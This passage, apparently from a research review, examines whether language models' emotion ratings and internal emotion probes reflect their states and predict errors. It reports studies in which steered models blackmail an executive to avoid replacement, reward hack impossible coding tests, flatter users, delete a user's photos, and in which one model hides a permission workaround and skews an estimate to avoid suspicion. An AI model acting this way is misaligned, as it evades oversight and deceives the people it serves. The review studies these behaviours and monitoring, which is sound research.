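In the first version of the paper, Martorell and Bianchi reached a much more favourable conclusion. They argued that small models can meaningfully report such states, and that ratings and probes could complement each other in tracking them. Their main experiments used the 3-billion-parameter Llama model in 40 conversations. The correlation between the rating and the probe reading before the question was 0.40 for focus and 0.76 for interest. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached 0.93 for wellbeing and 0.96 for interest.

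The revised paper reports a link of 0.11 for interest in that same 8-billion-parameter model before the question, and 0.88 after it. It doesn't explain why these results differ from the first version's, and several parts of the method changed at once. The researchers used more conversations and tested all four feelings in every model. They also built the probes differently, scaling each activation by how much it normally varies, and read them at one layer instead of five. The revised analysis adjusts for drift over the conversation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the results also differ within the opening turn, where drift plays no part. Correlations there were 0.26 to 0.65 in the first version and average 0.13 in the revision.

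A mistake about timing would not explain the results for both feelings. If the original readings had captured the state after the question, that could explain why 0.88 is close to 0.96. But in the 8-billion-parameter model, the link for wellbeing fell from 0.93 to 0.07 before the question and to 0.10 after it.

The revised paper's conclusion deserves more weight because it validates its probes without using ratings. In the first version, the researchers partly judged the probes by whether steering along them moved the ratings in the expected direction, and they left out two model–feeling pairs that failed this test when they compared models of different sizes. This favours agreement between probes and ratings, which is what the study was investigating. The revision also covers more models and adds the control readings in ordinary replies. Even so, such a large reversal between versions shows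 how much results of this kind depend on the details of the probe.

### What a probe may miss

A weak link between a rating and a probe doesn't by itself show which of them is inaccurate. The probes came from the replies of models told to act happy or sad, so they may measure a cheerful writing style more than the state a model is in when its work is going well. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledged in the first version of their paper that their probes might mix emotion with persona and style.

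A model may also represent a state such as interest as a combination of several directions, or as a more complicated pattern. A probe that measures only one direction would then miss part of the state, and the model's own rating could reflect the state more accurately than the probe does.

The validation tests also used strong displays of feeling. The researchers told models to reply in the happiest way possible, then gave them the opposite instruction, and the typical gap between the two sets of replies was about three standard deviations. A probe that detects a gap that large may still miss the slight changes in ordinary conversation. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the interest and focus readings rose over the conversations in the study's first version but fell in the revision. The two versions used different conversations, which may explain the reversal, but their probes may also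 have measured different things under the same names.

However, a poor probe would not easily explain why its readings, in the same model, tracked the rating more closely after the question than before it. Nor would it explain why steering the earlier reply had so little effect, unless steering along the probe also failed to change the relevant state.

### Putting a known state into the model

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by creating the state themselves, as Lindsey did when he injected concepts into Claude models. Lederman and Mahowald later found that open models detect that something is unusual more readily than they identify what it is. Hahami and colleagues suggested that the injection just made one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, more likely to answer yes to questions in general, which looks like detection when the question is whether anything has changed.

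*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) applied the method to an unpleasant state. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in several open models that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other experiences. Steering along this direction changed the models' behaviour, for instance by making fine-tuned models far more willing to press a button that would delete a user's photographs. Ferrara asked whether a model in this state would report it.

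Ferrara tested Llama 3.1 8B and the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen 2.5. He also tested both Qwen models with an adapter, a small add-on that removes their trained habit of denying that they have feelings. He added the pain direction while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. In a new turn, he asked the model whether anything had changed and gave it the options of pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing.

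A steered model might detect the change just by rereading its own odd answer. To test for this, Ferrara included a text-only condition in which the model saw the same altered answer with no direction added anywhere. If the model recognised pain equally often in both conditions, the internal state would have contributed nothing. Ferrara also ran trials with no steering, and others with random directions that disrupted the output about as much as the pain direction did.

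The models almost never reported pain. For the two smaller models, including the adapted Qwen, he tried 36 combinations of model, wording and strength, and 35 produced no reports of pain. In the other, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of the same 120 when it had only the text. The larger Qwen model named it in none of 2,880 trials, counting those with and without its adapter.

Yet the model still contained information about the state at the point where it began its report, where a probe could distinguish pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. Ferrara then trained small adapters to report the condition, using transcripts whose text was identical whatever he had injected. With these adapters, the models correctly reported the pain direction on all 40 tasks held out of training, so they could put this information into words once trained to do so.

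The state also affected decisions. Given a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction, depending on whether it had the adapter, and in 16% to 29% under the sadness direction. Someone relying on the model's reports would have had no warning of this behaviour, which is a more serious failure than a slightly inaccurate rating.

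The models may have failed because the steering stopped before they had to answer, so Ferrara kept it on throughout the question and the report. At about the strength used in the original pain study, pain still appeared in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 38% of reports, but with the same steering it also found pain in 38% of neutral passages that it had to judge as someone else's writing. The steering was affecting whatever the model wrote about emotion, including descriptions unrelated to itself.

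An unsteered copy of the model, judging the strongly steered answers as someone else's writing, named pain in 15% to 79% of cases, depending on the model. Having another model read the answers would have been a more useful way to detect such a state than asking the steered model how it felt.

This result may not hold for every feeling. When Ferrara kept the steering on, in 6 of 20 comparisons models named sadness or fear more often in themselves than in a neutral passage. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen, for example, named fear in 37% of its reports about itself and 7.5% of its judgements of the passage.

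"Pain" may also be a poor name for what he injected. With this direction injected, Llama completed "I feel:" with many words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but none for physical pain. A model might therefore have been right not to call the state pain, but a poor name would not explain why the models hardly ever reported any change.

A trained default answer could be a better explanation. Macar and colleagues traced the detection of injected concepts to internal features that suppress a standard negative reply. The unadapted 32-billion-parameter Qwen answered that nothing had changed in all 17,640 reports, whatever the condition. Removing the denial of feelings did not solve the problem. Under one wording, the smaller adapted Qwen gave a different stock answer, choosing "a pattern with no emotional character" in at least 90% of trials in every condition, including those with no steering.

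The trained adapters' success partly supports Perez and Long's idea that models could learn to report their states. But Perez and Long also hoped the skill would extend to states the models weren't trained on, and here it mostly did not. Ferrara trained Qwen on six directions and tested it on five others. Under the wording used in training, Qwen named the new ones correctly in at most 6% of trials and labeled sadness as pain every time. Llama got none of the new ones right. An operator would probably have to train such a reporter on the states that mattered, and a probe would then do the same job more directly.

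Example reports in the prompt can also change what a model reports about an injected state. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad gave three open models such examples while keeping the intervention on their activations fixed. When the examples came from a different intervention, the models' reports about affect-like states moved towards the answers in the examples. Stating which mechanism the report was about reduced the effect. A report that is accurate with one set of examples may therefore be accurate because of the prompt, and Konrad recommends changing the examples before concluding that the model has any access to its own state.

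### From the state to errors

The conversations in *Don't Ask* were not tests with right and wrong answers, so they cannot show whether the ratings predict mistakes. They do allow a rough estimate of how much warning could reach the user by way of a feeling. A correlation is the square root of the share of variance explained, so a share of 2% corresponds to a correlation of √0.02, or about 0.14. Suppose that the internal state has a correlation of 0.5 with errors, which would make it a good warning signal. If the rating has no connection with errors except through that state, the two correlations multiply:

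0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07

Such a rating would account for about half a percent of the variance in errors. For a model that gets 30% of its answers wrong, this is an AUROC of roughly 0.54, barely better than chance, assuming bell-shaped ratings with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Using the link after the question gives a higher AUROC. A share of 13.6% is a correlation of 0.37, which leads to a correlation of 0.18 with errors and an AUROC of about 0.61. But this assumes that the correlation of 0.5 also holds for the state after the question. There is little reason to expect that, because a question about length shifts the state just as far.

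An imprecise probe would make the estimate too low. If the probe's correlation with the real state were only 0.5, and its mistakes were unrelated to the rating, the rating's true correlation with the state would be 0.28 instead of 0.14. The state's correlation with the model's errors would also double, to 0.14. A model's state may vary more during a long coding task in which tests keep failing than in a friendly conversation, and wider variation could strengthen its correlation with the rating.

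The more doubtful assumption is that the rating has no other connection with errors. The general formula adds a term for that:

r(rating, error) = r(rating, state) × r(state, error) + p × √[(1 − r(rating, state)²) × (1 − r(state, error)²)]

*r* is the correlation between two quantities, and *p* is the correlation that remains between the rating and errors after controlling for the state. If *p* is zero, the formula reduces to the simple product. A *p* of −0.08 would cancel the 0.07. This could happen if a model rated its feelings as gloomy on sad subjects that it handled well.

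*p* would be positive if, for example, a model lowered its rating whenever a question looked like obscure trivia. A *p* of 0.3 would raise the correlation with errors from 0.07 to about 0.33, although another model could probably give the same warning after reading the question.

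## Whether emotional states inside a model go with its errors

A model's rating of its own feeling can warn of errors only if the underlying state correlates with errors. The estimate for Martorell and Bianchi's ratings used a guess of 0.5 for this correlation. Two kinds of experiment provide evidence about the actual correlation. In some, researchers steer a model into a state and count how often it then misbehaves. In others, they put the model under ordinary pressure, for example by repeatedly telling it that it is wrong, and track both its state and the quality of its work.

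### How Anthropic built 171 emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories for 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote twelve stories on each of 100 topics, such as a student losing a scholarship or a neighbour putting up a fence. The main character had to feel the emotion, but the story could not name it or use a direct synonym.

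They fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations over each one, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be clear. To get the vector for each emotion, they took the average for its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions, as the maze study did for its directions.

They also removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral conversations, to filter out influences unrelated to emotion.

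The researchers also tested whether the vectors detect more than vocabulary by using prompts that differ by a single digit. In one, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the dose rises from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the reading for "terrified" climbs in the model's later layers, even though the rest of the wording is the same and the user sounds just as cheerful.

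### Steering towards desperation

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that the company is about to replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished model recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

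Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05, or 5% of the usual length of the model's activations, raised the rate to 72%. Subtracting the "calm" vector at the same strength raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero.

Reward hacking, which means passing a test without doing the task, has more to do with ordinary errors. The researchers used seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. In one, the model has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, but the time limit for the longest list is about five times too short for Python's built-in function. The model can respond that the limit is unrealistic, or it can use a formula that works only because the numbers in the test lists rise in equal steps. That program gives wrong totals for other lists, but because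 it passes the tests, its user has no obvious reason to doubt it.

Across the seven tasks, the model reward hacked about 5% of the time when strongly steered against desperation and about 70% of the time when strongly steered towards it. On the list task, the unsteered model cheated 30% of the time. Steering at half the maximum strength raised this to 100% when towards desperation and lowered it to zero when against it.

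The effect of an emotional state on misconduct did not depend simply on whether the state was pleasant or unpleasant. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Subtracting "nervous" increased it, and the model then justified its threats coolly, with few moral reservations. Anger increased blackmail at low strength but reduced it at high strength, partly because an enraged Alex told the whole company about the affair and could no longer use it to threaten Kyle.

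Steering the model towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" made it more likely to go along with users who were wrong. When a user said that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory, but the model steered towards "loving" told the user that the paintings were a profound gift. Someone who took an internal reading of calm as a sign of reliability would therefore be less likely to get rigged code but more likely to be flattered.

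### Cheating in a composed voice

A user can detect trouble from the tone of a model's writing only if the tone changes when the internal state does. Sofroniew and colleagues published a transcript from the list task in which they had added the "desperate" vector but found "no clearly visible signs of desperation" in the text. The model noted that the built-in function was fast, failed the last test, examined the test data and wrote the formula. Its program checks whether the first ten numbers rise in equal steps and assumes that the rest do too.

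Subtracting "calm" led to the same kind of cheating, but the model's writing was very different. It wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", asked whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebrated when the tests passed. A user reading this text would have had fair warning, unlike in the other case.

The composed transcript is a single example, and the researchers don't report how many desperate runs were similarly composed. In the blackmail test, the same vector made the model's reasoning frantic. The example therefore shows that expressed emotion can fail to reveal a dangerous state, but not how often this happens. It also concerns the tone of the model's reasoning, not its answer when someone asks how it feels. But Ferrara's steered models seldom reported their state even when he asked, so there is little reason to expect a direct question to work much better.

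The desperation reading also changes during a task. In one unsteered run of the list task, the reading was low while the model tried the obvious solution. It climbed with each failed test, stayed high as the model considered a shortcut, and fell after the rigged program passed. Most of the signal had disappeared by the time the user received the bad code and might have asked how the work had gone.

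### No lasting mood

That drop fits a broader finding that the emotion vectors follow whichever emotion matters to the words the model is reading or about to write. They do not persistently follow the state of the assistant or of anyone else in the conversation. While the model reads a frightened user's message, the vectors mostly reflect the user's fear, and when it starts to reply, they reflect the tone of the reply. Readings on the last token before a reply correlated at 0.87 with those during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

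Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more durable state by training another probe on dialogues in which a character felt an emotion but hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe identified the right emotion out of fifteen between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content, which suggests that the probe had learned peculiarities of its training data.

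A model may not need a lasting emotional state, since it can work out the relevant emotion again from earlier tokens when needed. These probes may also miss a state that does persist. But if there is none, a model that rates how it feels after finishing a task has to reconstruct an emotional state from the transcript. That would help explain why ratings track probe readings taken before the question so weakly, and those taken after it more closely. A monitor that used these vectors to catch errors would have to read them throughout the task.

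### Feelings or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether the vectors represent emotions at all. They might instead represent features of the model's situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. People often describe having few options as desperation, so a vector made from stories about desperate people would also capture "few options left". On this reading, steering works because it makes the model continue as an agent in that situation would. The method could not separate the two explanations, because it recovers only the part of the model's representation that lines up with the 171 words.

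Peiris's evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Steering that model towards positive emotions made it take more destructive actions, while steering it towards negative emotions made it stop and think. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, restrained the model in the same way as a vector for paranoia. Peiris argues that perfectionism and paranoia have little in common as emotions, but that both could put the model in a situation that calls for care.

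In another episode in the system card, the model tried to prove a statement and could not. Its desperation reading rose during honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. The reading rose again briefly when the model doubted the trick, and then the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong answer an anomaly if the readings reflect emotions. That seems too strong, since a signal of progress would also be positive if the model had not noticed its mistake. But under either interpretation, the episode counts against using these readings to catch errors, because they were most reassuring when the model presented the wrong proof.

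Peiris also points to the model's calm tone when it cheated, suggesting that if desperation were driving the behaviour, more of it should produce visibly desperate text. This doesn't follow either, because a state can affect a choice without affecting the prose that describes it. Peiris later summarises the result as a change in tone without a change in behaviour, but Sofroniew and colleagues reported the reverse.

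Peiris proposes a test that is more useful than these arguments. It would run the emotion probes on two episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed something. In one, the model worked around a permission limit with code that erased itself. In the other, it deliberately widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic's published analysis of these episodes used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The analysis found active features for concealment and strategic manipulation, but the system card gives no emotion readings. If the probe readings stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the emotion vectors do not capture something important.

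Peiris also proposes running the autoencoder on the episodes of failure and reward hacking, which Anthropic had analysed only with emotion vectors. If features for reward hacking appear before the desperation reading rises, or together with it, Peiris would treat desperation as a by-product. Timing alone can't settle this, because a model might first represent that it is stuck, and this could lead to desperation that then affects its behaviour. A stronger experiment would change the situational features while holding the emotion readings fixed, and then do the reverse.

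The answer matters for monitoring. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a strong desperation reading could trigger human review. If Peiris is right, such a monitor might catch a model that cheats under pressure but miss one that calmly hides what it has done. For catching errors in a coding task, detecting "few options left" may even be more useful than detecting desperation, because it concerns the task directly.

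### Frustration without steering

Steering can push a model further than ordinary use would, so it matters whether states that arise naturally also accompany errors. In the maze study, Han and colleagues found that their welfare axis separated right answers from wrong ones when the model wasn't steered. The clearest natural case of something like distress comes from Google's Gemma models.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models tasks and rejected every answer. Some of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution. In one, the model had to make 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without getting 150 at any step, and was falsely told that a solution existed. After each attempt, the user said only that it was wrong. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the most negative emotional expression in each reply on a scale from 0 to 10.

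Over eight turns, the average score of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rose from 1.5 to 5.5. More than 70% of its conversations reached at least 5, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. At the top of the scale, Gemma's text broke down into capital letters and crying emojis.

The controls suggest that Gemma was responding to rejection rather than registering its own failures. When the user replied "Okay" or "Continue" instead of rejecting the answer, its score on the impossible puzzles stayed at about 1.7, even though any solution it offered was still wrong. Rejection could also bring out frustration when the answer was right. After a few rejections on easy questions, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, Gemma apologised for its repeated errors and called itself incredibly frustrated.

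Gemma's expressed frustration therefore depended more on what the user said about its answers than on whether they were correct. Users learn nothing from frustration that follows their own rejection of an answer, and they get no warning of mistakes they haven't noticed. Other models made mistakes on the same puzzles without any outburst. GPT-5.2, for example, conceded in otherwise technical prose that every expression it had offered was wrong.

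Frustration can build up over a long conversation partly because the model keeps reading its own gloomy text. When the researchers replaced Gemma's earlier replies with a note that they had been omitted, its average frustration score on the puzzles rose only to 3.4.

Soligo and colleagues provide much weaker evidence of a link between distress and performance than their study's title might suggest. They cite press reports of Gemini deleting a project after criticizing itself, but they did not measure accuracy in distressed conversations. Jhaveri and colleagues nevertheless list the study as evidence that distress worsens task performance.

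The closest thing to a measurement of this link is an experiment in which Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to prefer the calm reply in 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies. High-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and signs of negative emotion in the model's middle layers also fell. Its scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests did not drop, but they did not clearly improve either. Nobody rejects the model's answers in those tests, so the original Gemma was presumably not distressed when it took them. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether distress makes the model perform worse.

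### Rejection, cheating and arithmetic

Jhaveri and colleagues took the same Gemma model further and measured what it did after rejection. They propose three tests that a state should pass before anyone uses it to explain a model's behaviour:

- Different measures of the state should rise and fall together.
- The state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it.
- If training seems to have changed the state, the trained and untrained models should still differ when they continue exactly the same conversation. Otherwise the training may only have changed how the model writes.

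In the first test, the researchers compared conversations with and without rejection, matched by task and number of turns. Four rejections raised frustration in the model's text by 4.25 points out of 10 on ordinary user requests, and seven raised it by 2.75 points on impossible puzzles. The researchers also used emotion probes, a replication of the welfare axis, and a standard psychological questionnaire on which the model rated its negative feelings.

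All of these measures moved towards distress, but they peaked in different situations, so an operator's conclusion about the model's state could depend on which measure they used. The text and the frustration probe peaked on the ordinary requests. The model's own ratings peaked with a simulated user who kept changing the requirements. The desperation probe peaked in conversations with a person in crisis, where nobody had rejected anything. On the puzzles, the text showed high frustration while the frustration probe barely moved. When the user changed the subject to a refrigerator, the frustration in the text fell to almost nothing, but the model's own ratings stayed high.

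The second test used 72 new scenarios in which the model could break a rule after up to seven rejections, or after the same number of neutral replies. It could open a forbidden answer key, claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, agree with something false, or quit. The model misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% of the time after seven rejections. Nearly all of the increase came from reading the answer key, which rose by 38 percentage points.

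Internal readings of frustration and desperation, taken just before the model had the chance to misbehave, somewhat predicted misbehaviour. Each standard deviation increase in either reading was associated with about 31% higher odds of misbehaviour, which would raise a 50% risk to about 57%. Either reading alone would have an AUROC of roughly 0.58, assuming the readings are normally distributed. Frustration visible in the text did not predict misbehaviour. This supports the lesson of the composed cheating transcript with many more cases and without steering.

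To test whether frustration causes the cheating, Jhaveri and colleagues steered Gemma towards desperation. This lowered its misbehaviour by four percentage points, about as much as steering along a random direction did. The results for Claude were sharply different, but Jhaveri and colleagues used only small amounts of steering, so their result is weak evidence against a causal role.

Rejection did not make the model worse at arithmetic. The researchers altered a number in partly worked solutions and checked whether the model corrected the mistake as it continued. It did so about as well after rejection as after neutral conversation. For someone who wants to be warned of wrong answers, this null result matters more than the rise in cheating, because it suggests that a frustrated model may become more willing to break a rule without becoming more likely to miscalculate.

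Training also reduced frustration without consistently improving error correction. The researchers trained copies of Gemma on its own correct, calmly narrated solutions to mathematics problems, and some copies also practised finding and fixing planted errors. Frustration under rejection fell in both groups, but the copies with this practice repaired slightly more mistakes than the original model, while those without it repaired slightly fewer. A copy trained to have a joyful character was also less frustrated, but it caught only 25% of planted errors, compared with 41% for the original.

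In the third test, the trained models continued from exact copies of the original model's conversations. All of them had lower frustration and desperation readings and broke fewer rules, so the training had changed more than their writing style. But they also broke fewer rules after neutral conversations, which means most of the improvement had little to do with rejection. Only the joyful model and one trained on documents about coping with failure showed a drop in cheating that was specific to rejection, and they were also the only two that became worse at correcting errors.

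### When failure causes both

If researchers found that a model gave more wrong answers when it was frustrated, the frustration might have disrupted its reasoning, but failure could also have produced the frustration. A hard task leads to failed attempts and complaints from the user, which make the model sound frustrated, and it also makes the model's next answer more likely to be wrong.

Imagine 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. The model gets 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones wrong, and it is frustrated on 10% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones. Within each group, frustration has nothing to do with whether the answer is right:

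| Questions | Wrong when frustrated | Wrong when not frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Hard | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All | 31 of 70 (44%) | 29 of 130 (22%) |

Overall, frustrated answers are wrong twice as often as others. An operator could still use frustration to choose which answers to check, because it rises with difficulty and harder questions produce more errors. But a direct estimate of difficulty would work as well, frustration would not help find errors among equally hard questions, and calming the model would not reduce its errors.

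To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign the feedback independently of the model's performance. They could tell the model in a randomly chosen half of the conversations that its earlier answers were right, and in the other half that they were wrong, regardless of the truth. They would then ask the same unrelated question in every conversation and measure the model's emotional state before it answered. If accuracy fell after negative feedback, they could test whether the state was responsible by steering it back to normal, using steering in random directions as a control.

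A simpler way to test the warning signal would be to ask a model one question many times and compare the readings before right answers with those before wrong ones. The question's difficulty would be the same each time, so it could not explain any difference in the readings.

The Gemma studies use parts of this design. Both compare rejection with neutral replies on the same tasks, so task difficulty can't explain the rise in cheating. But seven rejections also give the model a practical reason to look for a shortcut, which could raise both its frustration and its cheating. The arithmetic test comes closest to the full design, because the model's errors were measured on a different task from the one where its answers were rejected. The model's accuracy on that second task did not decline.

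### Emotional wording in prompts

Studies of emotional prompts can control for question difficulty more easily, because researchers can ask the same question with and without an emotional sentence and see whether the answer changes. Earlier work suggested that phrases such as "This is very important to my career" could improve performance.

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. In most combinations of model, emotion and task, accuracy barely changed. The effects varied most on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, where an emotion that improved one model's accuracy could reduce another's. On medical questions, changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little further difference, and sentences written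 by people had much the same effect as those written by a model.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, putting an emotional sentence before the problem changed the accuracy of four models by between −1.8 and +0.5 percentage points, from baselines of about 94% to 95%. Paraphrasing the problem did more damage, lowering their accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, which produced more consistent gains than using one emotion throughout. They compared the program with fixed emotions and with no emotional sentence, but not with a program that chose among six neutral sentences. The benefit may therefore come from choosing a helpful wording for each question, whatever its emotional content.

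A smaller study, *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It added expressions of joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity to factual questions for GPT-4o mini. Accuracy changed by −0.1% to +2.2%, with the largest gain from encouragement. The study ran no significance tests, and accuracy without any emotional text varied from 89% to 93% across its comparisons, a larger difference than any of the effects. Joy and encouragement also tended to make the model's feedback on arguments and mathematics more positive, similar to the flattery Claude showed under steering.

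We can learn little from these results about frustration inside a model, because the feelings in the prompts belong to the user. Sofroniew and colleagues tested conversations in which a good reply would differ in tone from the user's message, and found a correlation of only 0.11 between Claude's emotion readings at the end of the message and at the start of the reply. A furious user may get a caring answer. A single sentence also puts less pressure on a model than seven rejections do.

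Steering the model's own state during reasoning tasks is a more direct test. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, did this with Qwen3-8B, varying how positive, intense and in control the state was. They report that performance does not rise or fall steadily along these scales. If errors increase at both ends of a scale, a rule that flags only high distress readings will miss the errors at the low end. The readings' AUROC for predicting errors could also be close to 0.5, even though the state affects performance.

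## Whether reported feelings predict wrong answers

A rating can predict errors without reflecting anything inside the model. Someone who only wants a warning of errors can therefore collect ratings alongside answers and count how often low ratings accompany mistakes, without examining the model's activations. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did this for seven ratings, three about feelings and four about competence.

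### Seven ratings for every answer

The twelve models tested range from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to commercial systems such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The standard tasks come from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests, and include naming chemical elements, fixing bugs and finding checkmate in one move. The hard tasks include competitive programming, questions about obscure facts that can lead models to make up answers, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each of the eight subject areas has about 400 questions at each difficulty level.

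The affective ratings predicted wrong answers poorly. In the larger models, none reached an AUROC of 0.65. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, even an AUROC of 0.71 required withholding half of the correct answers to reduce errors to 5%, so these ratings alone would be of little use to an operator.

Of the seven ratings, effort and ability did best. On the standard tasks, the best rating for each model had a higher AUROC than stated confidence, by an average of 10.1 percentage points in commercial models and 8.4 in open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. These figures slightly overstate the gain an operator could expect, because an operator has to choose a rating before seeing which works best. But the best rating was nearly always a competence rating, most often effort.

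The per-model figures for resolution, which measures how well a rating sorts answers into more and less accurate groups, show the same order. Resolution can never exceed 0.25. Averaged over the twelve models, it comes to:

| Rating | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.022 | 0.046 |
| Ability | 0.015 | 0.027 |
| Confidence | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| Understanding | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Pleasantness | 0.008 | 0.013 |
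| Goal relevance | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| Self-esteem | 0.007 | 0.014 |

One small model, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen 3, raises the average resolution of the affective ratings on the standard tasks. Its pleasantness ratings have a resolution of 0.045, higher than that of its stated confidence. Without this model, the average resolution for pleasantness falls to about 0.004.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked what each rating adds for someone who already has the stated confidence. They used McFadden's pseudo-R², which compares how well two models of the data fit:

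pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the ratings / log-likelihood with the base rate alone)

In the earlier example, seven of the ten answers were right. Predicting a 70% chance of being right for every answer gives a log-likelihood of −6.11. Predicting 83% for the calm answers and 50% for the anxious ones gives −5.48, so the label has a pseudo-R² of 0.10. On this scale, 0.2 is already a very good fit.

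Adding effort ratings to confidence ratings raised pseudo-R² by up to 0.11 on the standard tasks and 0.14 on the hard ones, with the largest gains in open models. For Claude on the hard tasks, adding ability ratings to confidence raised it by 0.115. Each affective rating added a negligible amount.

### Why pleasantness can look calibrated

Pleasantness ratings that cluster near their average look well calibrated only when the model's accuracy is close to that average. Suppose a model rates nearly every task 7 for pleasantness, which becomes 0.67 when we rescale the ratings to a range of 0 to 1. If the model gets 70% of the answers right, its squared calibration error is (0.67 − 0.70)², or about 0.001. If it gets only 40% right on harder questions but still rates them 7, the error rises to 0.07.

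The squared calibration error of GPT 5.2 mini's pleasantness ratings rose from 0.005 on the standard tasks to 0.164 on the hard ones, where the error of its stated confidence was slightly lower, at 0.150. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the error of the pleasantness ratings fell from 0.104 to 0.036. An operator who had checked either model on only one set of tasks would have misjudged how well calibrated its ratings were on the other.

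Pleasantness ratings also barely track difficulty across tasks. For GPT 5.2 mini on the standard tasks, the rank correlation between a task's average pleasantness rating and the share of its questions the model got right was −0.02. For average effort it was −0.66, so the model tended to make more mistakes on tasks where it reported more effort. Claude's pleasantness ratings correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.36, but less strongly than its confidence ratings, at 0.61.

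Part of the problem is that affective ratings are noisier than ability ratings. When the researchers replaced the numbers with phrases running from "not at all" to "completely", Claude's ability ratings agreed with the original ones at 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only 0.56 for self-esteem and 0.71 for pleasantness. The other three models they checked had a similar gap for self-esteem. A rating that changes with the wording of the scale is less able to track the quality of the answer.

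Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together. In most of the larger models they found two groups, one with pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance and the other with the competence ratings. In the smallest models, all seven ratings moved together. Pleasantness ratings may therefore predict errors in the small Qwen model, the exception, because it gives much the same rating whatever it is asked. That result is not evidence of a separate feeling that tracks errors.

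### Adding the ratings together

Averaging the seven ratings predicted wrong answers less well than using stated confidence alone. AUROC fell by 0.12 for commercial models and 0.07 for open models on the standard tasks, and by about 0.10 to 0.11 on the hard tasks.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute this to some ratings being more informative than others. An average gives the three affective ratings three sevenths of the weight, whether or not they are informative. Ties in the confidence ratings probably make the problem worse. Across all models, 37.3% of confidence ratings were 10 out of 10, and small differences in how pleasant the subject was can decide the order of answers with the same confidence.

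A learned combination avoids this by learning from past answers how much weight to give each rating. The researchers tried gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Trees can capture patterns that an average can't. For example, low ability could matter only when effort is high. On the hard tasks, boosting beat confidence alone by 0.107 in commercial models and 0.169 in open ones. Effort was the most important input, and goal relevance and pleasantness were the most useful of the affective ratings.

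The researchers see some sign that reported feelings help predict wrong answers when a program interprets them, since all the ratings together predict better than any single one. But they don't compare the four competence ratings with and without the three affective ones, so the gain could come entirely from combining effort, ability and confidence.

Some of this predictive accuracy may also come from ratings that reveal which task a question belongs to. Models got 94% of the questions right on one standard task, recognising what a speaker intends, and 4% on another, the pronunciation of Japanese characters. Ordinary cross-validation trains on four fifths of the questions and tests on the rest, so every task appears in both parts. If a task produces a characteristic set of seven ratings, a decision tree can learn that answers with those ratings are nearly always wrong. The tree could then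 predict errors on that task, but what it learned would not help with a task missing from its training data.

### Reasoning and recall

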